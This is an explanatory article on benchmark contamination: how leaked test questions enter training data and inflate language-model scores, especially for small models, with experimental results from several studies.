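# Pretraining on the test set: how leaked benchmarks inflate the scores of small language models

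## What leakage is and how it raises a score

Researchers and companies compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Leakage, which many papers call contamination, is the presence of a benchmark's test questions in a model's training data. A model can recall the answers to leaked questions instead of working them out, so its score can rise without any improvement in ability. The problem is most serious for small models, because a high score from one suggests that its makers have found a way to match the ability of larger models at lower cost, when leakage could also explain the score.

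### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small models have a few billion parameters or fewer, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network works through general text, much of it from the web. At every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token:

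loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

A token that the model gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the sum, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 99% adds 0.01. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Most developers then add post-training, on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with rewards for good outputs (reinforcement learning).

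A model can lower its training loss by learning a general skill or by memorising a passage. Suppose the training text contains an exam question followed by "Answer: C". Training lowers the loss by making "C" more probable after that question. The change in the parameters may reflect something general about the subject, or it may only link "C" to that exact wording. The loss on the passage does not distinguish between these changes, but only the general one helps the model answer a different question.

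### Two ways of scoring

Studies of leakage often use four benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics word problems with numeric answers. MATH contains harder problems from mathematics competitions, with worked solutions. HumanEval contains 164 short programming problems, each with unit tests, small programs that check whether submitted code gives the right outputs.

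For multiple-choice questions, evaluators often take the option that the model finds most probable as its answer. In the procedure described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), the software places each option after the question, runs the text through the model, adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens, and picks the option with the highest total. Every extra token lowers the total, so some evaluators divide it by the option's length. The options can be the full answer texts, or the prompt can list them under letters so that the model only has to rank A, B, C and D. This scoring suits base models because it restricts them to the given options. As *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out, even a half-trained model then gets a meaningful score.

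Pretraining raises the same log probabilities that are in that total, so training on a leaked question and its answer can directly raise the score, even if the probabilities change only slightly. For example, if a model assigns 30% to the wrong letter B and 25% to the right letter C, a leak that lifts C to 31% changes its answer from wrong to right, although the model remains far from certain.

The other way is to let the model write an answer and then check it. For GSM8K, the software finds the final number and compares it with the reference; for HumanEval, it runs the unit tests. Finding the answer in free text can take several steps. For multiple-choice questions, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first tried five text patterns in turn and then used a second language model to pick out the letter. A model relying on recall has to remember more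 here than when it ranks four letters, since it may have to reproduce a whole solution.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to leakage. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science exam questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 50.1% for Mistral-7B with full answer texts and 72.4% with lettered options. The same change lowered the score of an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, from 38.0% to 26.6%. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared six two-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text, and found that two defensible evaluation set-ups ranked them in largely opposite orders. A gap of ten or twenty points between two published scores is therefore not evidence of a leak unless both teams are known to have scored in the same way.

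### How test questions get into training data

Benchmarks can leak into training text without anyone intending to cheat. Developers often assemble that text before they know which benchmarks they will use, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*. Some benchmarks also come from the web, such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions whose passages were taken verbatim from web pages that any crawl may collect.

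Once a benchmark is public, copies multiply across code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Crawlers collect the repository files and the blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists these routes, along with post-training datasets that contain benchmark-like questions and answers. It also lists deliberate leakage, in which developers add test items to the training data to climb a leaderboard.

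Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, measured how much test material appears in large text corpora. They built a search index over 46 terabytes of text, covering the Pile (a training corpus from 2020), DCLM-baseline (filtered web pages up to 2022) and recent snapshots of Common Crawl (a public archive of the web). They cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions. For MATH, it uses a subset of 500 problems.

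| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl 2025-05 | Common Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Xu and colleagues traced matches from seven benchmarks and found four routes by which test items get into training data. The problems from AIME-2024, a mathematics competition, were on the web before anyone made them into a benchmark. An MMLU question matched an existing online source. Other benchmarks and online quizzes had reused GSM8K problems. Research papers also quote test items as examples. One paper in the Pile reproduces a question about what a red-tailed hawk is likely to swoop down on, with the correct answer, a gecko, written into the sentence.

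These percentages can understate or overstate how many test questions a model saw in training. The search was exact and case-sensitive, so it missed any question that someone had reworded or reformatted. But developers filter and sample web crawls, so a given model may never have trained on a question that appears in Common Crawl.

### Degrees of exposure

Dirty questions sometimes appear without their answers. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty entries appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% had no answer. In the first 2025 snapshot, the shares were 58% and 30.2%.

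Researchers disagree about whether a question without its answer counts as leakage. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, count questions leaked without answers ("input leak") as well as those leaked with them ("input-output leak"). Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example. Questions alone don't meet that definition, but Palavalli and colleagues still expect them to help a little by making the model familiar with the kind of text in the test.

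A reworded test question matches the original less closely but still carries the same information. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) observes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions can remain in the training data after a developer deletes the exact questions. A training item worded differently from a test question but sufficient to solve it is called a semantic duplicate.

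The training split, a separate set of questions that many benchmark makers release for training, is further removed from the test itself. OpenAI mixed the training splits of GSM8K and MATH into the training of GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a form of leakage because it gives one model an advantage that its rivals may lack, while Palavalli and colleagues regard it as the ordinary way to learn a task. Material of the same kind, such as word problems from other textbooks, is further removed still. It is clearer to use "leakage" only for test material itself, in whatever wording, and "training on the test task" for the training split and everything similar to it.

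Scores do not always show the difference between the two. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on general instructions mixed with benchmark questions, each repeated three times, and trained a clean counterpart without the benchmark questions. The first model scored 89.2% on the leaked MMLU questions, and the counterpart scored 45.1%. On MMLU questions outside the leaked set, they scored 47.5% and 40.6%, so nearly all of the gain on MMLU came from training on the exact questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the first model gained almost as much on questions it had never trained on as on the leaked ones, scoring 86.1% against the counterpart's 26.9%. Presumably TruthfulQA questions share a pattern that a model can learn, such as the popular answer being wrong.

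Palavalli and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model. They trained one copy on test items from several summarisation datasets and another on an equal number of similar items from outside the test, and the two mostly scored alike. Comparing a model trained on test items with one given no extra training therefore overstates how much the first gains from recalling those items. Part of the gain comes from practice at the task, and only a control model with the same amount of practice can separate the two effects.

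### From exposure to a higher score

A score is evidence of ability only if the questions are new to the model. People who quote an MMLU score care about the questions that users will ask later, and they use the test as a stand-in for those. If the model can recall the test, its score is weak evidence of how well it will answer other questions. A small model that matches a much larger one may be unusually able, or it may have been trained on the test, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

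Even a small model has room to memorise a benchmark's answers. The answer key to 10,000 questions with four options each takes 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, while a model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two gigabytes. The model also needs space to recognise each question, but it has plenty for that too.

Exposure to a test question does not guarantee a higher score. Singh (2026) argues in *LeakScale* that whether a question was in the training data and how much its presence changed the score are separate matters, and tested the second by experiment. Singh invented 2,048 small programming tasks in which the right choice among four depended on an arbitrary fact that no one could work out. Singh trained two add-on sets of parameters for each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Without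 exposure, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. With exposure, it rose by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The effect was real but far short of full recall, even though each fact had occurred 32 times in each of two formats. Singh applied the add-on parameters at reduced strength, so the exact sizes of these gains should not be carried over to ordinary pretraining.

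A simple formula connects exposure to the reported score. Let g be the clean score, which the same model would have had without the leak. Let f be the share of the test that leaked, and m the model's accuracy on the leaked questions. The model answers the remaining share, 1 − f, at its clean rate, so

reported score = (1 − f) × g + f × m = g + f(m − g)

The second term, f(m − g), is the inflation. Chai and colleagues derive a more general formula for a test from which a detector has removed some of the suspect questions. Without a detector, their formula has this same form.

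On a test of 1,000 questions with g = 40%, f = 30% and m = 90%, the model gets 280 of the 700 clean questions right and 270 of the 300 leaked ones. Its reported score is therefore 55%, an inflation of 15 points. A leaked share of 30% is plausible, since 27.7% of MMLU's questions turned up in DCLM-baseline. An accuracy of 90% on leaked questions is a stronger assumption, because many of them occur only once or twice in a very large corpus. If m equals g, the inflation is zero however much of the test has leaked.

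The formula also shows why the same leak can raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's. With f at 30% and m at 90%, a model with a clean score of 70% rises to 76%, a gain of 6 points. A model that guesses among four options has a clean score of 25% and rises to 44.5%, a gain of 19.5 points, which puts it above an uncontaminated model that scores 40%. This calculation assumes that the weak model recalls the leaked answers as well as the strong one does, which needs to be tested by experiment.

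This rests on two assumptions. The first is that the leak doesn't change accuracy on the other questions. It did in the Mistral experiment, where accuracy rose 7 points on MMLU questions outside the leaked set. The second is that the leaked questions are a random sample of the test. If they are harder or easier than the rest, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, the score on the clean questions no longer estimates g for the whole test.

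## Small models trained on the tests outscore models fifty times larger

In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues published an early direct demonstration of how much a leak can raise a small model's score. They trained small models on the tests themselves. After this training, phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, scored 75.05% on MMLU. LLaMA-65B, a Meta model with fifty times as many parameters, scored 64.50% without this training.

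### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues started from four released models: GPT-Neo-1.3B, phi-1.5, OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They chose models whose developers had published details of the pretraining data or had checked it for leaks. They then continued the training of each model on four mixtures of benchmark data:

1. the auxiliary training data that comes with MMLU;
2. the training splits of all the benchmarks in the study;
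3. those splits plus the test prompts, meaning the task descriptions and worked examples that precede a question in the evaluation;
4. the splits, the prompts and the test sets.

The evaluation covered sixteen tests: MMLU, seven question-answering tests, three reasoning tests and five reading comprehension tests. The table shows the results for MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. Each cell gives three percentage scores: before the extra training, after the third mixture and after the fourth. The third and fourth mixtures differ only in the test sets, so the change from the second score to the third is the effect of leaking the test itself.

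| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 24.04 → 36.15 → 52.25 | 23.29 → 34.13 → 70.31 | 2.05 → 5.76 → 3.11 |
| phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 42.87 → 46.80 → 75.05 | 44.97 → 47.18 → 92.92 | 28.51 → 19.26 → 22.82 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 26.49 → 48.31 → 87.31 | 33.87 → 41.64 → 97.87 | 3.34 → 17.82 → 29.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42.95 → 56.04 → 96.34 | 41.30 → 50.26 → 99.23 | 12.96 → 30.17 → 37.60 |
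| LLaMA-65B, no extra training | 64.50 | 52.30 | 48.90 |

With the test sets in their training data, phi-1.5 beat LLaMA-65B on ten of the sixteen tests, GPT-Neo did so on eight, and OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-2-7B each did so on fifteen. GSM8K was the only test on which LLaMA-65B outscored all four.

In the inflation formula, f(m − g), f is 1 for this experiment because the whole test leaked, so the reported score is m, the accuracy on leaked questions. The earlier worked example assumed an m of 90% for both a weak model and a strong one, so the leak helped the weak model more. In this experiment, m on MMLU ranged from 52.25% for GPT-Neo to 96.34% for LLaMA-2-7B. If 30% of MMLU leaked and each model answered the leaked questions with the same accuracy as here, the weaker model would gain less, about 8 points for GPT-Neo compared with about 16 for LLaMA-2-7B. The number of parameters can't fully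 explain the differences in m, because phi-1.5 and GPT-Neo are the same size and ended 23 points apart.

### What the training splits add

Much of the rise occurred without any test questions in the training data. Training on MMLU's auxiliary data alone raised GPT-Neo's MMLU score from 24.04% to 35.84%, OpenLLaMA's from 26.49% to 43.12% and LLaMA-2's from 42.95% to 51.61%. The score of phi-1.5 rose by only about 3 points.

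The name of this dataset is misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it consists of about 100,000 training questions (30 million tokens) from other multiple-choice benchmarks, not MMLU-style questions set aside for training. Training on these questions raised the scores of GPT-Neo and OpenLLaMA from close to the 25% expected from guessing to well above it.

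The four models probably learned how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than much history or law. Results on C3, a Chinese reading comprehension test, support this. None of the models had seen much Chinese in pretraining, and the MMLU training data comes from English-language benchmarks. Yet training on that data raised LLaMA-2-7B's C3 score from 37.72% to 78.10%, above LLaMA-65B's 71.40%. Adding all the other training splits raised it by only another 0.2 points.

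Some of the starting scores also look too low to reflect the models' abilities. On the middle-school part of RACE, an English reading comprehension test, LLaMA-2-7B began at 28.45%, below the much weaker GPT-Neo at 36.19%. After training on all the splits, LLaMA-2-7B scored 61.88%. Part of that gain probably came from a capable model learning the kind of answer the evaluation required.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of training on the test task across 56 base models. With the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using the MMLU auxiliary set for multiple choice and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on each benchmark, statistically indistinguishable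 from zero.

Memorised test questions could also have produced the original gap, so the researchers tested the models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the best ending for a passage. When they scored the full answer texts, newer models had no significant advantage on either test. When they presented the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. A model that had memorised the questions should have done better in both formats. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared when the researchers scored answer texts instead of letters. They conclude that this advantage probably comes from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than from leakage.

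*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) shows that a leak of the test itself leaves a different trace. Xiao and Cheng studied Llama-2-7B models that another team had fine-tuned on known data. They measured how much more accurate each model was on the original questions than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same gap for the model before fine-tuning. The gap grew by 18.7 points for models trained on the test set. It changed by −1.2 points, effectively zero, for models trained only on the legitimate training split, though there were only two such models. Practice on the training split therefore seems to carry over to reworded questions, while much of what a model gains from the test set depends on the exact wording.

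Adding test prompts to the training splits raised MMLU scores by at most 4 points. The prompts had a larger effect on GSM8K, where OpenLLaMA rose from 9.10% to 17.82%. On RACE, phi-1.5 overtook LLaMA-65B after training on the splits alone, scoring 54.42% and 52.34% on the two parts against 53.00% and 48.00% for the larger model. Zhou and colleagues stress that phi-1.5 also led on both parts after training on splits and prompts together.

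Developers openly train on benchmarks' training splits. The recipe for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's project to train a 561-million-parameter chat model for about $100, includes the MMLU auxiliary data in a stage after pretraining (Willison, 2025). *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026), a study of model architecture, uses a similar recipe with 100,000 MMLU auxiliary questions and 8,000 GSM8K problems. For Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an exposure score of 100% on GSM8K's training split and 27% on its test set, as would be expected if the developer trained on the split and took care to remove the test set.

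Adding a benchmark's training set to pretraining can make small models look closer to large ones than they are on other tasks. Meta tried adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the last phase of pretraining for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% on GSM8K's validation questions and by 6.4% on MATH's, while the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data for that phase. OpenAI included such data in GPT-4's training, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) recommends treating the model's GSM8K result as something between a score from a few examples in the prompt and a score after full tuning on the benchmark.

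### Where the leak did not help

GPT-Neo scored only 52.25% on MMLU after training on its test set, below the 57.80% of LLaMA-30B, which had no extra training. After the same training, GPT-Neo scored 88.17% on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, so it had clearly memorised a good deal. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference or say how many times the models went through the data, which makes it hard to tell whether GPT-Neo had reached a limit or needed more passes.

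On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, phi-1.5 fell from 28.51% to 22.82% even though its training data contained the test. Training on the MMLU data alone cut its score to 10.24%. Using all the training splits raised it to 14.94%, adding the prompts to 19.26%, and adding the test set to 22.82%. The leaked test therefore helped by about 3.6 points, but not enough to offset the loss from the multiple-choice training.

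The other models also lost their ability to write answers. After training on the MMLU data, LLaMA-2-7B dropped from 12.96% to 2.43% on GSM8K and from 25.88% to zero on CoQA, a test of written answers in a conversation. OpenLLaMA dropped from 54.97% to 0.63% on CoQA. Scores this close to zero suggest that the models had begun to answer everything with an option letter. The two larger models recovered once the training mixture included examples with written answers, and adding the leaked test data then raised their CoQA scores to about 80%. It raised GSM8K scores by 11.6 points for OpenLLaMA and 7.4 for LLaMA-2, far less than the gains of 39 and 40 points on MMLU. GPT-Neo's GSM8K score fell slightly when the test set was added. Even with the test in their training data, all four models got most of the GSM8K problems wrong.

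### Damage to other abilities

Zhou and colleagues also looked for side effects on three tests that had no part in the training: LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage; XSum, where it summarises a news article; and HumanEval. For this, they trained three of the models, leaving out phi-1.5, on only the benchmarks' training splits. The results therefore show the effect of training on a narrow set of benchmark questions, not of leaked tests in particular.

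LLaMA-2-7B's scores fell most. Its accuracy on LAMBADA dropped from 68.20% to 61.00%, and its score on XSum for overlap with the reference summaries dropped from 8.67 to 0.25. On HumanEval, where the model had ten attempts at each problem, its score fell from 26.83% to 8.54%, or from 44 solved problems to 14. OpenLLaMA also declined on all three tests. GPT-Neo barely changed, and its small rise on HumanEval amounts to one extra problem out of 164.

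Further fine-tuning repaired some of the damage. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general instructions and compared them with models that had received the same fine-tuning without the benchmark training. LLaMA-2 recovered to 8.55 on XSum, against 8.64 for its counterpart, so it had kept its ability to summarise. It remained behind on HumanEval, at 20.73% against 28.66%, and on LAMBADA, at 53.60% against 60.30%.

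However, a leak doesn't always cause such damage. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, fine-tuned ten newer models of 3 to 34 billion parameters on benchmark data, after three detection methods had found no sign of earlier leaks. The mild version mixed the benchmark with 20,000 general instructions and trained for one pass, while the intensive version used the benchmark alone for three passes. Scores rose significantly in the vast majority of cases. The models still correctly answered more than 90% of the questions they had previously got right, and their loss on unrelated text stayed stable. Loss on ordinary text is a less demanding test than writing a program, so some harm may have gone unnoticed. Even so, a model trained on the test can still do well elsewhere, so evaluators can't take good results elsewhere as proof that a model is clean.

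### A leak in the last round of training

The main limitation of the Zhou experiment is the timing of the leak. The models trained on concentrated benchmark data at the very end, just before being tested. An accidental leak usually scatters a few copies of some questions among billions or trillions of tokens of other text. Zhou and colleagues say that leaks during pretraining might give different results and that they lacked the computing power to find out. They also always leaked each test in full. Their scores are best read as showing what a developer could achieve by cheating, and they are a poor estimate of the effect of an accidental leak.

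Timing also mattered in the GPT-2 Large experiments of Palavalli and colleagues. The model that trained on the test last beat all the others. Training on test items had little advantage over training on similar ones when it came earlier and the models finished with the ordinary training split.

Some released models have memorised entire test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports base models that reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. This doesn't show at which stage of training the models were exposed to them.

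Later work has tested scattered leaks by including them in pretraining from the start. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model on text that contained one copy of each MMLU question with its answer. It scored 23.13%, compared with 22.87% without the leak, and both scores are below the rate for guessing. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted far more questions at random positions and found substantial gains. The size of the gains depended on the model, the number of copies and the amount of other training text.

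## How model size and the number of copies set the size of the gain

Multiple-choice answers take up very little of a model's capacity, about 28,000 bits for MMLU's 14,042 test questions. Written solutions take more. If a test set has 1.4 million tokens, and a model that has never seen it needs about 5 bits to encode each token, memorising it word for word takes about 7 million bits.

### How much a model can store

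Researchers estimate a model's capacity by training it on material that it can only memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings of tokens, which contain no general pattern to learn. They calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings with and without the trained model's predictions, and counted the difference as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the memorised amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The largest model in their table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to models with hundreds of millions or billions is an extrapolation.

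Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on facts about invented people, such as birth dates and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it occurred 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with that of Morris and colleagues to give a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for models that learned to attach random labels to inputs. Of these tasks, attaching random labels is the closest to learning an answer key.

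All these models trained only on the material to be memorised. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk" in a further experiment, the capacity for useful facts that occurred 100 times fell by a factor of 20. The table applies each estimate to a model with 124 million parameters, the smallest in the experiments described below.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity (million bits) | Share taken by MMLU's answer key | Share taken by 7 million bits of solutions |
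|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 446 | 0.006% | 1.6% |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 248 | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 124 | 0.02% | 5.6% |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 97 | 0.03% | 7.2% |
| Facts seen 100 times, mixed with junk | 0.05 | 6 | 0.5% | 113% |

The answer key fits easily in every case, but the written solutions would exceed the model's capacity in the last. Even the last row may overstate that capacity, because a leaked test usually makes up far less than an eighth of the training data and most of its questions occur fewer than 100 times. Still, lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why GPT-Neo scored only 52.25% on MMLU after training on the test set. At 2 bits per parameter, its 1.3 billion parameters could hold the test's answer key about 90,000 times.

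### Recognising the question

An answer is useful only if the model can connect it to the right question. A conventional program could do this by storing a 32-bit fingerprint of each question's wording next to the 2-bit answer. For MMLU, this would take about 480,000 bits, or 0.2% of a 124-million-parameter model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. But a language model has no separate table of questions, so training has to adjust the same parameters that handle all other text until the question's wording makes its answer more probable.

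The effect of a leaked question can depend strongly on the format in which it leaked. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted test questions between 0 and 256 times. For WinoGrande, a test in which the model decides which of two words fills a gap in a sentence, they inserted some questions as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. The models did worse on leaked questions tested in the other format than on questions they had never seen. For questions leaked as multiple choice and tested as completed sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

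Each WinoGrande question has a twin with slightly different wording and the opposite answer. The models did worse on the twins of leaked questions than on unseen questions. Presumably they matched the twin to the leaked question and gave the answer they had memorised.

Small models may also fail to learn rare material because their parameters are better used on other text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Models below a critical size reproduced almost none of the facts, while those just above it reproduced more than 60%. The critical size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the mixture. When they made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after seeing each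 biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity reduces its loss most by first storing whatever improves the most predictions. For a small model, that means common patterns in web text. A larger model has already learned most of these, so rare facts become worth storing.

A leaked multiple-choice test may not have such a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues' models had to write out each fact exactly, whereas a slight change in probabilities can raise a multiple-choice score.

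### Scattering test questions through pretraining

To measure how model size and the number of copies affect the gain, Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They added questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks to this text: MMLU, HellaSwag, PiQA, WinoGrande, Social-I-QA, BoolQ and ARC-Easy. They inserted each question separately at random positions, with its correct answer, in the exact format used for evaluation. Different groups of questions appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and 10,000 questions never appeared. Every group contained the seven benchmarks in the same proportions.

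The researchers took the option text with the highest probability per token as the model's answer. The same model answered both the leaked and the held-out questions, so they could estimate its clean score without training a second model. The difference between its two scores is m − g in the inflation formula, the gain on a leaked question.

This method works only if training on the leaked questions doesn't help a model answer the held-out ones, and the benchmarks contained many near-duplicates. HellaSwag has one item about a woman holding and then playing a violin and another about a man doing the same. An ARC-Easy question about a toy boat and an MMLU question both ask what a wave transfers (energy). Bordt and colleagues removed such duplicates, including about 4,400 of the 14,042 MMLU questions. They then compared a heavily contaminated model, which scored over 97% on the leaked questions,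 with a clean one. On the held-out questions, the two scored 42.2% and 41.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

The main results come from compute-optimal training, which uses about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla and gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computing. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

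| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 80.70 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 89.20 | 95.50 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 92.95 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 91.85 | 95.40 |

(The paper's own table gives 32 copies for the fourth column of scores, but its description of the experiment gives 36.)

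The smallest model scored 56.92% on questions it had seen 12 times. The largest model, with 13 times as many parameters, scored only 52.06% on questions it had not seen. Four copies of each question were enough for the model with 350 million parameters to pass 52.06%.

These scores apply when every question in the test has leaked. If only a share f leaked, the smallest model's reported score at 12 copies would be 42.22 + 14.70f. It would match the largest model's clean score if 67% of the test leaked at 12 copies, 26% at 36 copies, or 18% at 144 copies. At four copies, it would fall short even if the whole test leaked. DCLM-baseline was found to contain 27.7% of MMLU questions. If that share of the test leaked, with 12 copies of each question, the smallest model's score would rise by only about 4 points.

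### Why a few copies favour large models

If the smallest and largest models train on the same leaked questions, a few copies of those questions widen the gap between their scores. On unseen questions, the largest model leads the smallest by 9.8 points. Its lead grows to 19.5 points at four copies and 25.4 at 12, then shrinks to 11.2 at 36. At 144 copies, the smallest model leads by a point.

Each gain can be read as a share of the questions the model misses without a leak. The smallest model misses 57.8% of the questions without a leak, and the largest misses 47.9%. With four copies, the smallest model gets about 10% of its missed questions right, and the largest gets 32%. The shares rise to 25% and 63% with 12 copies, and to 94% and 90% with 144.

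When there are few copies, the gain depends mainly on how much a model retains from each one, and the larger model retains more. With many copies, both models know nearly all the answers, so the gain is limited by how many questions each would otherwise have missed, and the weaker model would have missed more. The assumption that weak and strong models recall leaked answers equally well therefore holds at 144 copies in this experiment but is far from true at four.

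The smallest model has less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-Neo, and its score at 144 copies also confirms that lack of space isn't the obstacle. The model missed only 3.55% of the questions copied 144 times, and 21.8% of those questions came from MMLU. Even if every miss was an MMLU question, it got about 84% of the leaked MMLU questions right.

### How small a leak can matter

The dose, meaning the share of training tokens that comes from leaked test material, can be tiny and still raise accuracy. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions adds about 0.5 million tokens to 15.5 billion, a dose of about 0.003%. Four copies, a dose of about 0.013%, raised the model's accuracy on those questions by 15.6 points.

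Bordt and colleagues estimate from this result that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. They had tried single copies in preliminary experiments and often found differences of one or two points, too close to the margin of error to be useful.

The gain depends on more than the leaked questions' share of the training data. Compute-optimal training gives a larger model proportionally more text, so the same 10,000 questions make up about 0.02% of the smallest model's training data and 0.0016% of the largest model's. The largest model still gained more from four copies of the questions than the smallest did, even though their share of its data was 13 times smaller.

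Extra training text weakens the effect of a leak, so the gain differs more between model sizes when all models train on the same amount. When each model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. But in the compute-optimal series, the gain from four copies levelled off at about 15.6 points for both the 774-million and 1.6-billion-parameter models, so that series gives no reason to expect the gain to keep rising with size when the training text grows too.

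### An earlier study that found much less

Earlier, Jiang and colleagues added whole test sets to the pretraining data of models with 124 and 774 million parameters, which were also trained on compute-optimal amounts of text. Their gains were much smaller. Even 60 copies of MMLU raised the larger model's score only from 22.9% to 23.9%, still below chance.

The scoring method probably explains much of the contrast. Jiang and colleagues had their models choose among the letters A to D, while Bordt and colleagues compared the full texts of the options. A small model that cannot use the lettered format may memorise a lot about a question without linking it to the right letter. Jiang and colleagues also used at most 20 copies with the smaller model, far fewer than the 144 that produced nearly complete recall.

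Leaks raised scores more on other tests. On SQuAD, where the model writes a short answer to a question about a passage, the smaller model's score for word overlap with the reference answer was 9.07 without a leak. It rose to 9.78 when only the test's texts leaked and to 11.45 when the answers leaked as well. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy rose from 48.34% to 54.89% when only the texts leaked, but to just 51.02% when the answers leaked too. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the added prompts and labels acted as noise for such short texts. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the difference is weak evidence about recall.

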